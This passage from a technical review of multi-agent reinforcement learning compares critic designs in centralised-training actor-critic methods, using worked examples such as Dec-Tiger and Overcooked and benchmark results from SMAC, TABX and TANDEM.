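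In this example, the state critic favours the right action when λ is above about 0.82. At λ = 0.95, a common setting, the estimate for listening is 6.93. MAPPO with a state critic may therefore be much less biased than the theorem suggests, though with noisier estimates.

### Adding the history back

If we average a history-state critic's values over the states possible after a given history, we get exactly the joint-history value, by the same argument as with the teammates. The gradient is therefore correct on average.

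For the agent that has heard "left" twice, listening is worth 10.71 if the tiger is on the left and −98.96 if it is on the right, averaged over what the teammate has heard. Given the agent's history, these cases have probabilities of about 97% and 3%, so the average value is 7.40 (calculated with unrounded probabilities). That average is correct, but a few updates use a value of about −99 for a sensible choice. The tiger's position adds variance in the same way as a teammate's choice of drink, because the actor can't respond to either.

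| Critic | Gradient on average | Variance of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | Correct | Lowest of the correct ones |
| Joint-history | Correct | At least that of the decentralised critic |
| History-state | Correct | At least that of the joint-history critic |
| State | Can be wrong | At least that of the joint-history critic wherever its values are right on average |

A state critic is therefore never better than a joint-history critic in both respects, as long as both are fully trained.

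### Critics that are still learning

In practice, critics are neural networks that learn from limited data while the agents' policies keep changing. Under these conditions, the critics with the best theoretical properties are often the hardest to train.

In the Morning Game, a joint-history critic always receives the same reward for cereal with milk, so it can learn the payoff table in a few episodes. A decentralised critic receives either 3 or 0 for cereal, depending on agent 2's choice, and after ten samples its estimate is typically still off by about 0.5. If agent 2 then starts to pick milk 90% of the time, the correct decentralised value of cereal rises from 1.5 to 2.7 and the critic's estimate lags behind, while the joint values stay at 3 and 0. In longer tasks the joint values would change too, because future rewards depend on all agents' future actions, but the joint-history critic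 still has less to relearn.

Histories are also harder for a critic to learn from than states. After four steps of listening in Dec-Tiger, one agent can have heard any of 16 sequences of sounds, and the two agents together any of 256 combinations, while there are only two states. A critic that receives histories has to learn which parts of them matter, whereas a state critic gets a short, accurate description of the situation from the start.

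Lyu and colleagues call the resulting error "approximation bias". They describe the choice of critic as a trade-off, because giving the critic more information tends to reduce this bias but increase the variance of the policy updates. They do not expect any one critic to be best on every task. When the nature of a task is unclear, they recommend the history-state critic, because it is correct in theory and the state makes its values easier to learn. When no simulator can supply team-wide information, they recommend decentralised critics.

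You can't always tell from an algorithm's name which critic it uses. Lyu and colleagues describe MAPPO's critic as receiving both history and state, while *TANDEM* (2026) describes one that receives only the state. The method in *TANDEM* tries to get the advantages of both full and partial information from a single state critic. It evaluates the critic once on the full state and once on only the part that one agent can observe, then mixes the two results in the actor's update.

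### Which tasks are safe for a state critic

The state critic is exact if the team's future from each state does not depend on the histories that led there. This requires the state to determine how the agents will act from then on.

The simplest case is a task in which each agent reacts only to its latest observation and the state determines what each agent observes. In Meeting in a Grid, for example, an agent that sees its own location, which the state contains, walks to the agreed cell. Most of SMAC comes close to this case, because an agent sees whatever is within its range without error, and Lyu and colleagues argue that units farther away rarely affect what it should do.

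A state critic can also be safe on a task that requires memory, provided the state contains what the agents have to remember. On SMAC's map 3s_vs_5z, a Stalker needs to remember when it last fired. The state includes the time until its weapon is ready, so a state critic can predict when the Stalker will turn and shoot. Comparing recurrent and reactive policies is therefore an unreliable way to tell whether a state critic will do harm.

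Giving the critic only the state causes problems when the agents' behaviour depends on what they have found out, because a state normally describes the world and not what each agent knows about it.

| Task | What the agents' next actions depend on | Does the state contain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting in a Grid, own location visible | Their own locations | Yes |
| SMAC, 3s_vs_5z | When each Stalker can fire again | Yes |
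| Capture Target | Whether each agent has seen the target yet | No, but this matters mainly early in the episode |
| Dec-Tiger | The sounds each agent has heard | No |
| Overcooked V2, new layouts | Whether a cook has read the recipe sign | No |

An invented version of Overcooked shows how a state critic discourages agents from gathering information. A cook can go straight to the pot and guess between two recipes, earning 20 points if right and losing 20 if wrong, or first make a detour to read the sign, which loses 2 points. Reading the sign raises the expected reward from 0 to 18.

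Suppose the cook currently makes the detour half the time. A state critic values standing at the pot at 10, the average of 20 and 0, whether or not the cook is informed. It therefore estimates that the detour loses 2 points and gains nothing. At λ = 0, the updates make the detour less frequent. The average value of standing at the pot then falls towards 0, and the critic still estimates that the detour loses points. A critic that also receives the cook's history can distinguish the two cases and credits the detour with the 20 points it leads to.

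### Giving the critic only part of the state

Lyu and colleagues consider critics that receive either the whole state or none of it. Outside simple simulators, designers often have partial information about the state, such as an extra camera or a record of one hidden variable. In *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (2026), Ebi, Ernst and colleagues proved for a single agent that the critic can receive any signal that depends on the state, along with the history, without biasing the gradient. The proof again averages in two stages, first over the signal and then over the history.

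The result also holds for teams at any single point in training, because the teammates' policies are fixed at that point and agent i can treat them as part of its environment. The teammates' observations are then another hidden signal. Adding their histories to a decentralised critic makes it a joint-history critic, so the 2021 result that the two critics have equal gradients is a special case.

The choice of signal still affects how quickly the critic learns. Adding a signal to the critic's inputs never increases, on average, the variance in future reward that the inputs leave unexplained. A signal helps most when one history is compatible with several states that lead to very different rewards, as with the two tiger positions. Ebi and colleagues propose two ways to choose a signal. One measures, before training, how strongly a signal is related to the errors in predicting reward from the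 history alone. The other checks after training whether the signal improved the predictions. In their experiments, critics with well-chosen partial signals matched or beat critics with the full state.

### Borrowing the actor's memory

In practice, a critic can't receive a whole history either. It receives a recurrent network's summary, which may lose information. Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025), in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, call this loss "aliasing". If an agent's memory in Dec-Tiger holds only the latest sound, it is "left" both after "left, left", when the tiger is on the left with probability 0.97, and after "right, left", when that probability is 0.5. A critic that receives only this memory must give both situations the same value. Because the critic also learns from its own later estimates, that value may not settle even at the correct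 average of their values.

Lambrechts and colleagues compare bounds on the error after a limited amount of training. If the critic receives only the memory, the bound includes terms for the difference between what the memory and the full history imply about the state. If the critic also receives the state, those terms disappear. Their analysis explains why the state helps, but it does not predict how much the state helps a neural network, because it covers only one agent, a fixed rule for updating the memory, and a critic that is a weighted sum of given features.

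A history-state critic normally has its own recurrent network, separate from the actor's. Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion*, prove that it doesn't need one. The critic can receive the state together with the memory the actor already has, and its values and gradient are then the same as those of a full history-state critic. The proof follows one step of the task:

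1. The actor's choice depends only on its memory.
2. The next state depends only on the current state and that choice.
3. The next observation depends only on the next state.
4. The next memory depends only on the old memory, the choice and the new observation.

The state and the memory together determine the probabilities of everything that follows, even if the memory has lost much of the history. Neither is enough alone, because the state doesn't include what the actor remembers and the memory doesn't include where the tiger is.

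They tested this with a simulated drone that uses a camera to chase another drone, with 20 training runs per critic. In an open arena, a state critic did as well as the memory-state critic. When a wall could hide the other drone, the memory-state critic was slightly ahead, as expected, since the pursuer then has to remember where its target was. The history-state critic, which has its own recurrent network, learned more slowly in both arenas.

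A fourth critic received the state, the latest camera image and the previous action, and learned nothing useful. Louette and colleagues attribute this to its lack of memory. But the state critic received less information and learned well, so the failure more likely comes from training a critic on raw images.

Their proof covers one learning agent against an opponent with fixed behaviour. For a team, the same four steps work only if the critic receives every agent's memory along with the state, because each teammate's next action depends on its own memory. If the critic receives the state and only one agent's memory, the gradient can be biased again. *Cross-Modal Navigation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a team with a critic that roughly meets this condition. It receives a summary of all the agents' histories, the state, and the beliefs that agents with microphones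 have formed from what they hear. The critic and the actors share the network that summarises the histories, and the paper includes a proof that adding the beliefs and the state doesn't bias the critic's values.

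## Which critic wins on which benchmark?

Extra information can make a critic's values easier to learn but the actors' updates noisier, and we can't tell from theory which effect is larger on a given task. The widest set of experiments comes from Lyu and colleagues. In 2021, they compared decentralised critics with joint-history critics, and in a follow-up paper they added state and history-state critics. They used plain actor-critic methods, not PPO, and trained 20 teams per method on each task. They chose the settings for the 2021 comparison by grid search.

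| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Go Together, Merge, Small Box Pushing, three easy SMAC maps | Decentralised and joint-history critics about equal |
| Dec-Tiger | Decentralised ahead |
| Cleaner, Find Treasure, Cross, Antipodal | Decentralised ahead or more reliable |
| Capture Target | About equal on small grids, decentralised ahead on large ones |
| Most SMAC maps, in a separate test with COMA | State critic best |
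| Predator and Prey | History-state critic best |
| Move Box | Only the state critic reaches the far destination |
| Recycling Robots | No critic learns to collect large items |

The joint-history critic did not clearly beat the decentralised one on any of these tasks.

A tie means only that no large difference appeared. With 20 runs per method, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.9 standard deviations and is less likely to detect smaller ones. Some tasks also leave little room for the critics to differ. In Go Together, each agent sees both agents' positions, so the two critics receive almost the same information. The three SMAC maps from 2021 (2s_vs_1sc, 3m and 2s3z) are among the easiest in the set. Lyu and colleagues chose them because both methods, in their basic form, struggled on harder maps.

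### Dec-Tiger and noisy updates

Lyu and colleagues used the version of Dec-Tiger that ends when a door opens. Teams with decentralised critics learned to listen and cooperate adequately. Teams with a joint-history critic stopped listening and opened the same door on the first step, for an average reward of −15. They attribute this to the joint-history critic's noisier updates, and the arithmetic of the first step supports that explanation.

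The table gives the expected total for each combination, without the time limit, if both agents still choose at random among the three actions.

| Agent 1's action | Teammate opens left | Teammate opens right | Teammate listens | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens left | −15 | −100 | −46 | −53.7 |
| Listens | −46 | −46 | −54 | −48.7 |

A decentralised critic gives the averages, so it favours listening by 5 points every time. A joint-history critic gives the individual entries. If agent 1 tries each action once, opening the left door looks better than listening in four of the nine possible pairs of entries, worse in three, and equal in two. The average still favours listening, but a run of unlucky updates can push both agents towards opening the same door, and then neither gains by changing its action alone.

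The Guess Game tests this explanation better than Dec-Tiger does, because the researchers varied the noise directly, which they did not do on Dec-Tiger. Two agents try to name each other's hidden bit, and in the full version both can also choose a safe action that gives a reward of 5 whatever the bits are. Since guessing averages 0, the safe action is best. Teams with decentralised critics found it reliably, but teams with a joint-history critic found it less reliably. Raising the rewards for guessing from ±10 to ±100 made the joint-history teams do worse, and training on larger batches of episodes, which average out noise, eased the problem.

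In Cleaner, two agents explore a maze with two paths and earn a point for every new cell. They should split up, but with the joint-history critic both took the longer path and left the shorter one uncleaned. In Find Treasure, Cross and Antipodal, agents have to navigate without getting in each other's way, and some runs with that critic never settled on the best solution. Lyu and colleagues attribute these results to noise as well, but they did not run a test like the one on the Guess Game.

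### Larger grids in Capture Target

In Capture Target, the joint-history critic fell further behind as the grid grew from its smallest size (4 × 4 according to the 2021 paper, 6 × 6 according to the follow-up) to 12 × 12. Lyu and colleagues argue that a larger grid increases the noise from teammates' observations "and nothing else".

But a larger grid also makes the reward rarer. Two agents moving at random are both on the target about once in 1,296 steps on a 6 × 6 grid and once in 20,736 steps on a 12 × 12 grid. The joint-history critic also has more to learn, because two agents and the target have 64 times as many combinations of positions on the larger grid, compared with 16 times as many for one agent and the target. It may therefore have fallen behind because of inaccurate values rather than noisy updates. Repeating the experiment with larger batches, as in the Guess Game, would help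 to distinguish these explanations.

### When the critic receives the state

For the SMAC comparison, Lyu and colleagues used COMA, an actor-critic method that compares an agent's action with its other possible actions while holding its teammates' actions fixed. They changed only the critic. The state critic did best on most maps, as expected on a benchmark where agents rarely need to know more than they can see.

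The result is the opposite on Predator and Prey. In each 25-step episode, three slow predators chase a faster prey around a plane with two landmarks, and the team earns 10 whenever a predator touches the prey. The prey follows a fixed rule and runs to the spot farthest from the predators. Each predator sees only what is within a certain radius, so it may have to remember where the prey went. In the 2021 comparison, decentralised and joint-history critics performed about equally at every radius. In the follow-up, the history-state critic beat both the state critic and the history critics, most clearly late in training. This fits the theory that the state helps the critic learn and the history keeps the critic's values from misleading the actors.

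In Move Box, only agents trained with the state critic moved the box past the near destination, which gives a reward of 10, to the far one, which gives 100. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the critic's bias happened to push the agents out of the poor solution. Bias may not be the cause, because a state critic is biased only if agents act on information that the state lacks, and a pair carrying a box has little such information. The state critic may simply have learned faster from the few early deliveries to the far destination, since it only has to learn about positions, not sequences of them. Either explanation fits the results. In Recycling Robots, the state critic didn't help in this way, and every team kept to the small items.

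### IPPO, MAPPO and the critic's input

Neither critic clearly won with PPO on StarCraft either. In *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (2020), De Witt, Gupta and colleagues found that IPPO did as well as or better than leading centralised methods on SMAC. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (2022), Yu, Velu and colleagues found that IPPO came close to MAPPO on most maps. The two later performed almost identically on SMACv2.

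Yu and colleagues also tested what to feed MAPPO's critic on SMAC:

| Critic's input | Result |
|---|---|
| All agents' observations, joined end to end | Weakest, and the input grows with every agent |
| The state that SMAC provides | Better, but weak on harder maps |
| That state plus one agent's own observation | Strong |
| The same, without duplicated features | Strong, and sometimes slightly better |

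These differences probably depend more on how easily the critics learn than on how much information they receive. The team shares one reward, so in principle the expected total reward is the same whichever agent the critic is evaluating. Most of an agent's observation can be computed from the state. But the observation lists distances and available targets directly, while a network that gets only the state has to compute them.

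This study also helps to resolve a disagreement over whether MAPPO's critic receives only the state, as in *TANDEM*, or the history as well, as Lyu and colleagues write. *TANDEM*'s description matches the formula in the MAPPO paper, V(s). Lyu and colleagues' description is closer to the public code as commonly run on SMAC, where the critic's input combines the state with one agent's observation, and the critic is recurrent if the actors are. A recurrent critic's memory then covers what it has received about one agent over time, which is less than the histories of the whole team.

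Giving the critic the team's observations in addition to the state hardly matters on SMAC. The state there determines what every agent observes, so a sequence of states already contains those observations. It matters on Dec-Tiger, because the state is the tiger's position, which doesn't reveal what the agents heard. A result for "MAPPO" on a task that requires information gathering is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper lists the critic's inputs.

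### Replacing the state with noise

Marchesini and colleagues tested whether the state helps in a different family of methods. QMIX and its successor QPLEX have no critic, but they use the state during training to set the weights that combine the agents' value estimates. The researchers replaced the state with random numbers, or with zeros, and trained on SMACLite, a lightweight copy of SMAC. They tuned the altered versions separately on one map, 5s10z, and got these average returns:

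| Method | True state | Random numbers | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 15.8 ± 0.4 | 14.5 ± 1.4 | 14.7 ± 0.1 |
| QPLEX | 16.2 ± 2.1 | 18.0 ± 0.6 | 18.3 ± 0.8 |

Marchesini and colleagues conclude that the state may not be the best input for these methods, but the evidence is mixed. QMIX did better with the true state than with zeros, by more than twice the margin of error. QPLEX did better without the state, but its result with the state is so uncertain that the difference could be chance. Tuning also mattered a good deal, because random numbers hurt QMIX significantly before the researchers adjusted its settings to them. A study that tunes one version and reuses the settings for another could mistake an effect of tuning for an effect of the information.

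In the same paper, DuelMIX beat the older methods on a large Box Pushing grid. All the methods compared used the state, so the gain came from how DuelMIX learns and combines the agents' estimates.

### TABX

In *TABX*, Lee, Oh and Lee (2026) built a battle simulator in which researchers can vary how much the agents need to know. Units see a fan-shaped area in front of them, and bushes hide anyone inside. Attacks hit whatever is in front of the unit, so agents have to turn and aim. The team trained IPPO and MAPPO on eight scenarios, with five runs each.

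IPPO won more often in the crossfire, vsrangers and ambush scenarios. In crossfire and vsrangers, agents can judge a fight well from their own observations, so the state adds mostly irrelevant detail. In clover and ribbon, where enemies start out of sight or hidden, MAPPO's critic estimated future reward much more accurately than IPPO's. When Lee and colleagues made trained teams fight each other instead of the simulator's scripted enemies, MAPPO did best on average.

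Part of MAPPO's advantage in accuracy comes from the measurement method, which compared each critic's estimate with the average result of many simulated fights under the current policy. Suppose enemies are equally likely to be hiding on the left, where the team's true value is 0.9, or on the right, where it is 0.3, and the agent can't tell which. A perfect decentralised critic estimates 0.6, so its error is 0.3 either way if the simulated fights start from the true positions. That error is unavoidable for a critic that sees only what the agent sees, and it doesn't push the actor in the wrong direction.

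Across the TABX experiments, lower critic error went with higher return (a correlation of −0.82), which Lee and colleagues take as confirmation that better estimates lead to better play. Causation may also run the other way. A team that wins 95% of its fights has more predictable results than one that wins half, so its returns are easier for the critic to predict. With only five runs per method, a difference must be about two standard deviations for a standard test to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so the smaller gaps between IPPO and MAPPO may be due to chance.

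### One network, two critics

Differences between networks can be mistaken for differences between critics. The experiments in *TANDEM* can separate the two because the method evaluates one critic network on both the full state and a single agent's view of it. They also include versions that update the actors with only one of the two evaluations.

The experiments used three kinds of task, each with two harder setups and one control that removed most or all of the hidden information. In Discovery, robots with short-range sensors search for targets. In Sampling, robots with noisy observations collect rewards from an unknown field. In Wildfire, firefighters put out spreading fires and occasionally leave to refill. MAPPO's critic received only the state in these experiments.

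| Setup | MAPPO | TANDEM's network, full state | TANDEM's network, one agent's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery, small | 2.63 | 4.12 | 3.81 |
| Discovery, larger | 5.48 | 9.10 | 7.14 |
| Discovery, control | 5.99 | 6.67 | 6.72 |
| Sampling, less noise | 37.42 | 40.21 | 40.32 |
| Sampling, more noise | 31.68 | 36.92 | 36.71 |
| Sampling, control | 39.19 | 41.16 | 41.16 |
| Wildfire, open | 251.5 | 288.0 | 272.6 |
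| Wildfire, more open | 315.3 | 298.0 | 309.8 |
| Wildfire, control | 42.40 | 48.00 | 48.00 |

In the Sampling and Wildfire controls, both versions of TANDEM's critic receive the same information and score the same. MAPPO's critic also has the full state, but MAPPO scores 5% lower on Sampling and 12% lower on Wildfire. That gap must come from something other than the critic's information, such as the networks. On the larger Discovery map, changing the critic's information changes the score by 1.96, while MAPPO and TANDEM's network with the full state differ by 3.62.

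The critic that saw the full state did better than the one that saw a single agent's view on four setups, worse on three and the same on two. The largest gain, on the larger Discovery map, may be real, but the researchers trained each version only once. Their significance tests compare 100 evaluation episodes of the same trained teams, so they can show whether one trained team is better than another, but not whether a second training run would produce the same ranking.

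The complete method, which mixes the two evaluations, had a higher average return than MAPPO, QMIX and four other established methods on eight of the nine setups. But on the larger Discovery map it scored 6.91, less than either of its simplified versions in the table. The paper lists a comparison with matched networks as future work.

### Maintaining machines with spare parts

Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026), in *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, compared methods on tasks in which each agent decides when to inspect or repair one component of a deteriorating four-component system. The system works as long as at least k components do. With k = 4, every component is essential. With k = 1, one is enough, so the agents should neither all pay for repairs at once nor all leave them to each other. The system is small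 enough to compute a near-optimal policy for a single controller that receives all the information. Most benchmarks for learned teams lack such a policy for comparison.

On average, the decentralised teams finished 0.3% short of that policy when every component was essential and 10.3% short when one was enough. In the second, harder case, the best method used a centralised critic and shared parameters between the agents, and finished 6.3% short.

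That is only weak support for centralised critics. The four methods' gaps to the single controller averaged 10.3%, with a spread of 3.9 points, and the best method's gap was 6.3%, about one spread below the average. If the four methods were equally good and differed only by luck, the best would typically finish about that far ahead of the average. It's also unclear how much of the 6.3% any team could recover, because the single controller knows every inspection result, while the agents have to act separately, as in Dec-Tiger.

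### Shared parameters and larger teams

The method that won on the maintenance task also shared parameters, which can favour either kind of critic. A decentralised critic shared by ten similar agents gets 10,000 local histories from 1,000 steps of play, while a joint-history critic gets 1,000 joint histories, each ten times as long. The decentralised critic's advantage is less than tenfold because the ten histories from one step are not independent, but it is separate from any effect of the information each critic receives. MAPPO's agent-specific input partly offsets this advantage by giving its critic a separate example for each agent.

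Theory also predicts that a centralised critic's updates become noisier as teams grow, but the experiments hardly test this. When Lyu and colleagues added a third robot to Small Box Pushing, the two critics still performed about equally. The larger Discovery map has more agents, but it also has more targets. SMAC has maps with up to 27 agents, but they also differ in unit types and difficulty, so comparing them doesn't isolate team size. A clean test would change only the number of agents and keep the task, the network and the amount of data per critic the same.

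### How the choice of tasks decides the ranking

Even if every comparison were fair, an average over many tasks would depend on which tasks the researchers included. In an invented example, a state critic scores 90 on every SMAC map and 40 on every task that requires agents to gather information, while a history-state critic scores 80 on the SMAC maps and 70 on the information-gathering tasks. This pattern resembles what Lyu and colleagues found on SMAC and on Predator and Prey. The table shows three suites of ten tasks, with a rank of 1 as the best.

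| SMAC maps | Information-gathering tasks | State critic: average rank | History-state critic: average rank | State critic: average score | History-state critic: average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 80 | 78 |
| 6 | 4 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 70 | 76 |
| 2 | 8 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 50 | 72 |

With both critics unchanged, the state critic wins the first suite and loses the last. In the middle suite, the state critic has the better average rank because it wins more tasks, but the history-state critic's larger margins give it the better average score. The state critic has the better average score only if more than three-quarters of the tasks are SMAC maps, as in a suite made up of the 14 original SMAC maps and four information-gathering tasks (78%).
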